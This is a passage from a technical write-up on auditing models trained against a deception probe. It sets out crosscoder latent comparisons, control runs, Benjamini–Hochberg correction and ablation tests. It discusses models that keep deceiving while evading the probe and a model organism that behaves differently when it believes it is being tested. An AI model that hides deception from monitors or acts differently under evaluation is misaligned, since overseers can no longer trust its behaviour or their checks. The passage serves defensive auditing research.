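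Setting these latents to zero lowered the trained models' scores on the selected questions by 14 to 46 points. Strengthening them in the starting models raised scores by 12 to 56 points. The selection exaggerates both effects, because the trained models had answered all of these questions correctly, so any disturbance could only lower their scores, while the starting models had failed them all and could only improve. Most questions had four or five options, so random guessing alone would have added 20 to 25 points to the starting models' scores. The largest gains are well above that, but the smallest are not. An auditor who selects prompts this way should repeat the intervention with random latents that are about equally active.

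Yu and colleagues used a control of this kind. A round of imitation before distillation had raised a student's average score on mathematics competitions from 17.6% to 22.0%. They took a student trained without that round and, without changing its weights, adjusted its latents to match how the better student used them. This brought its accuracy close to the better student's, but the same changes applied to shuffled latents did not.

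Which model to intervene on depends on how the latent changed. If a latent seems to have lost its role in the trained model, ablating it in the control shows whether deception depended on it. If a latent is new, ablating it in the trained model shows whether any remaining deception depends on it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared SAE latents before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled misalignment more strongly than any other, which gives some reason for optimism about this approach.

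A causal result should also hold in a different dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this on vision models by matching latents between SAEs trained with different seeds. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed its ablation test in three settings, while none of 4,608 randomly matched pairs passed. A pass is therefore good evidence for a latent, but failures are too common to rule one out.

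### Testing behaviour while limiting false alarms

The auditor also needs a behavioural check that uses neither the probe nor the crosscoder. This check should cover side effects that nobody predicted, but an auditor who searches through enough possible differences will find some by chance.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) address this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* by separating the search from the test. They group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models. For each group, a language model reads roughly 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second language model then receives the proposal and individual answers to new prompts, without labels showing which model wrote them. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits the proposal's description of one model or the other. They use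 a Mann–Whitney test to check whether the scores rank one model's answers above the other's more often than chance.

With 135 proposals and a 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

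with $q = 0.05$, then accepts the first $k$ proposals. Suppose five proposals have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the correction accepts three. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted proposals should be false. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a stricter rule, would accept only one. The same correction works for a list of latents.

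Pope and colleagues tested three kinds of change, averaging over three runs:

| Change to the model | Accepted on 135 personality topics | Accepted on 50 groups of prompts about people and other entities | Accepted on 15 groups of prompts about misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

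The test rejected all 135 differences that the method proposed, which is encouraging, but this doesn't rule out side effects from the unlearning. On prompts about people and other entities, the unlearned model gave slightly vaguer and less accurate answers (an average AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania and the USSR, apparently because one of its ten edits concerned Albania's capital.

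An accepted difference is only a description that helps tell two models apart, and parts of it may be wrong. The test also can't identify what caused the difference. Two control runs with different seeds are different models, so with enough prompts they would probably produce accepted differences too. An audit should apply the method to a control and the trained model, then to the two controls, and compare the results. Pope and colleagues add that sampling typical answers can miss rare failures.

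When a test finds nothing, the auditor should report how large a change it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with a 90% interval around each result. One model, fine-tuned on data that were 75% harmful, stayed within 3 percentage points of its control on a measure of self-interest, which is a useful bound. For some other models, 30 test scenarios were too few to rule out a change of 5 points, so those results show only that the test detected nothing. Even the useful bound held only when the model reasoned before answering, and the same model scored 30 points lower with reasoning switched off.

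### What each explanation predicts

With these pieces in place, the three explanations for a falling signal make different predictions:

| | (a) The behaviour is gone | (b) The behaviour stays and the signal misses it | (c) Ordinary drift made the signal stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on a separate measure | Well below the control's | Close to the control's | Close to the control's, whether high or low |
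| Latents | Those that drove the behaviour fire less, and no others replace them | The old ones turn or go quiet, and others fire on the same texts | The same ones turn in the control and the trained model |
| Control run | It still shows the behaviour, and the probe still detects it | It still shows the behaviour, and the probe still detects it | The probe misreads it too |
| Artefact that could imitate this pattern | Complete shrinkage, or text that fails to bring out the behaviour | Latent decoupling, or an unlucky difference between seeds | Turn markers or activation scales that set the starting model apart from the other two |

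Minder and colleagues' latent scaling test helps with shrinkage and decoupling, and the second control helps with differences between seeds. Comparing the three models' constant vectors and average activation lengths would reveal some of the scale problems.

The predictions about latents apply to the model's own answers. A model that has stopped deceiving can still recognise deception in a novel, so neither a deception latent that fires on other people's text nor a newly trained probe that works well is evidence against (a). The explanations can also combine, for example if training removes half of the deception and the probe misses the rest.

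### An invented example

Suppose a model deceives users on about 40 of 100 test prompts. The developer trains it with a penalty from a deception probe, and the probe's flags fall from 40 to 3. These numbers are invented.

The auditor trains a three-decoder crosscoder and flags 300 latents whose firing changed substantially between the starting model and the trained model. Of these, 210 changed about as much in the control run, so ordinary training probably explains them, which leaves 90. Repeating the comparison with a second control run in place of the trained model leaves 30, which is the number to expect by chance. The signal might therefore account for about 60 of the 90.

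The null comparison gives only a count, so the auditor doesn't know which 60 of the 90 latents reflect real changes. The auditor can test all 90 by steering and ablation, or raise the cut-off. If a stricter cut-off leaves 50 latents in the real comparison and 5 in the null, the expected share of false alarms falls from a third to a tenth, but some real changes may be lost. The 210 latents are also worth a quick look, because the signal may have enlarged a change that ordinary training had started.

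Among the 90, the auditor finds an old latent that fires on deceptive answers in the starting model and the control but hardly ever in the trained model. A new latent fires on the same kind of answer in the trained model. The auditor then checks each answer against what the model demonstrably knew, a measure that training never used. There are three possible results:

| Result | Control: deceptive answers | Control: probe flags | Trained model: deceptive answers | Trained model: probe flags |
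|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports (a) | 39 | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| Supports (b) | 39 | 38 | 36 | 3 |
| Supports (c) | 39 | 5 | 36 | 3 |

Suppose the audit produces the result in the middle row. Ablating the new latent reduces the trained model's deceptive answers from 36 to 15, while ablating similar random latents only reduces them to 35. This is strong evidence for (b), and it shows that the new latent helps sustain the deception.

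The auditor can use this table to tell the explanations apart without the crosscoder. If a trustworthy separate measure exists, the crosscoder mainly helps the auditor explain the result and decide where else to look. If none exists, the auditor has to rely much more on checking whether other latents have replaced the old one, and the conclusion is weaker.

### What the audit could miss

An auditor who reads only latents never sees the reconstruction error. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 study, tested whether such an auditor misses evidence of training. It trained detectors to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. In controlled tests on Pythia, a family of open models, detectors did worse when they had only the SAE's reconstruction, and detectors that had only the error recovered much of what was missing. The error was more informative than the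 reconstruction in all ten pairings of model and SAE, across six model families. Checks on document length, activation length and word choice didn't account for the pattern, and neither did a test with shuffled labels.

The study shows that an SAE can discard evidence of fine-tuning that a simple detector could still use. It concerned memorised documents, so it doesn't show that evidence of deception would also end up in the error. An auditor can test for discarded evidence with little compute by training a new probe on the error alone, with labels from the separate behaviour measure. A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that part of the error is nonlinear. This part contains fewer unlearned features than the rest and is a poor basis for training further SAEs, but it still affects the model's predictions.

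**Other layers.** *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) distinguishes two results of unlearning. Deletion removes the representation from every layer, while suppression leaves it in the intermediate layers and masks it at the output. A crosscoder on a late layer could make suppression look like deletion, and one on a middle layer could miss the masking, so that the model appears unchanged. The audit therefore needs crosscoders at several depths, which multiplies the compute required.

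A short instruction can change a model's behaviour across a whole set of prompts. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The model added the sign to 5% of its answers to HarmBench prompts, but to 94.3% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation. An audit that used only one of these settings would miss how the model behaves in the other.

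**Assumptions shared with the probe.** A linear probe and a crosscoder both look for concepts as directions, often at the same layer. If the model stores a concept in another form, both may miss it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Donnelly and colleagues used the section sign as a label and tested ten probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. None of them could reliably predict the label, perhaps partly because they all came from the starting model. A crosscoder also learns from the trained model's activations, but the study didn't test one.

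### Keeping the audit tool out of training

A dictionary used to train a model can't give independent evidence about the result. Suppose one of its latents activates at 5 on deceptive answers, and training penalises that activation until it falls to 0. An auditor who checks the same latent afterwards will see 0 whether the model has stopped being deceptive or has only stopped activating that latent when it deceives. A probe used in training has the same problem.

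The correlation between an internal signal and success can fail to hold even without training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a small pilot in which some SAE latents in a robot-control model were associated with success. Choosing among candidate actions by a reward built from the latents produced much higher rewards than choosing at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

Using the dictionary indirectly creates a weaker form of the same problem. A developer who audits a model, adjusts the training and audits again until the list of latents looks clean is selecting models by the dictionary's readings, even though no gradient passes through the dictionary. Choosing the best of 20 runs by the same audit has a similar effect. The developer can limit this by recording how often anyone consults the audit and by having people who took no part in the training do the final audit.

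The auditors would train new crosscoders on the finished model, with new seeds and different text. Some evidence suggests that new tools help, since newly trained probes still detected toxicity in Wehner and Fritz's probe-trained models. But a new crosscoder is only partly independent, because it still assumes that features are sparse and linear. If the training signal came from a sparse dictionary, the audit should also include a method with different assumptions, such as Diff Mining, which doesn't read activations.
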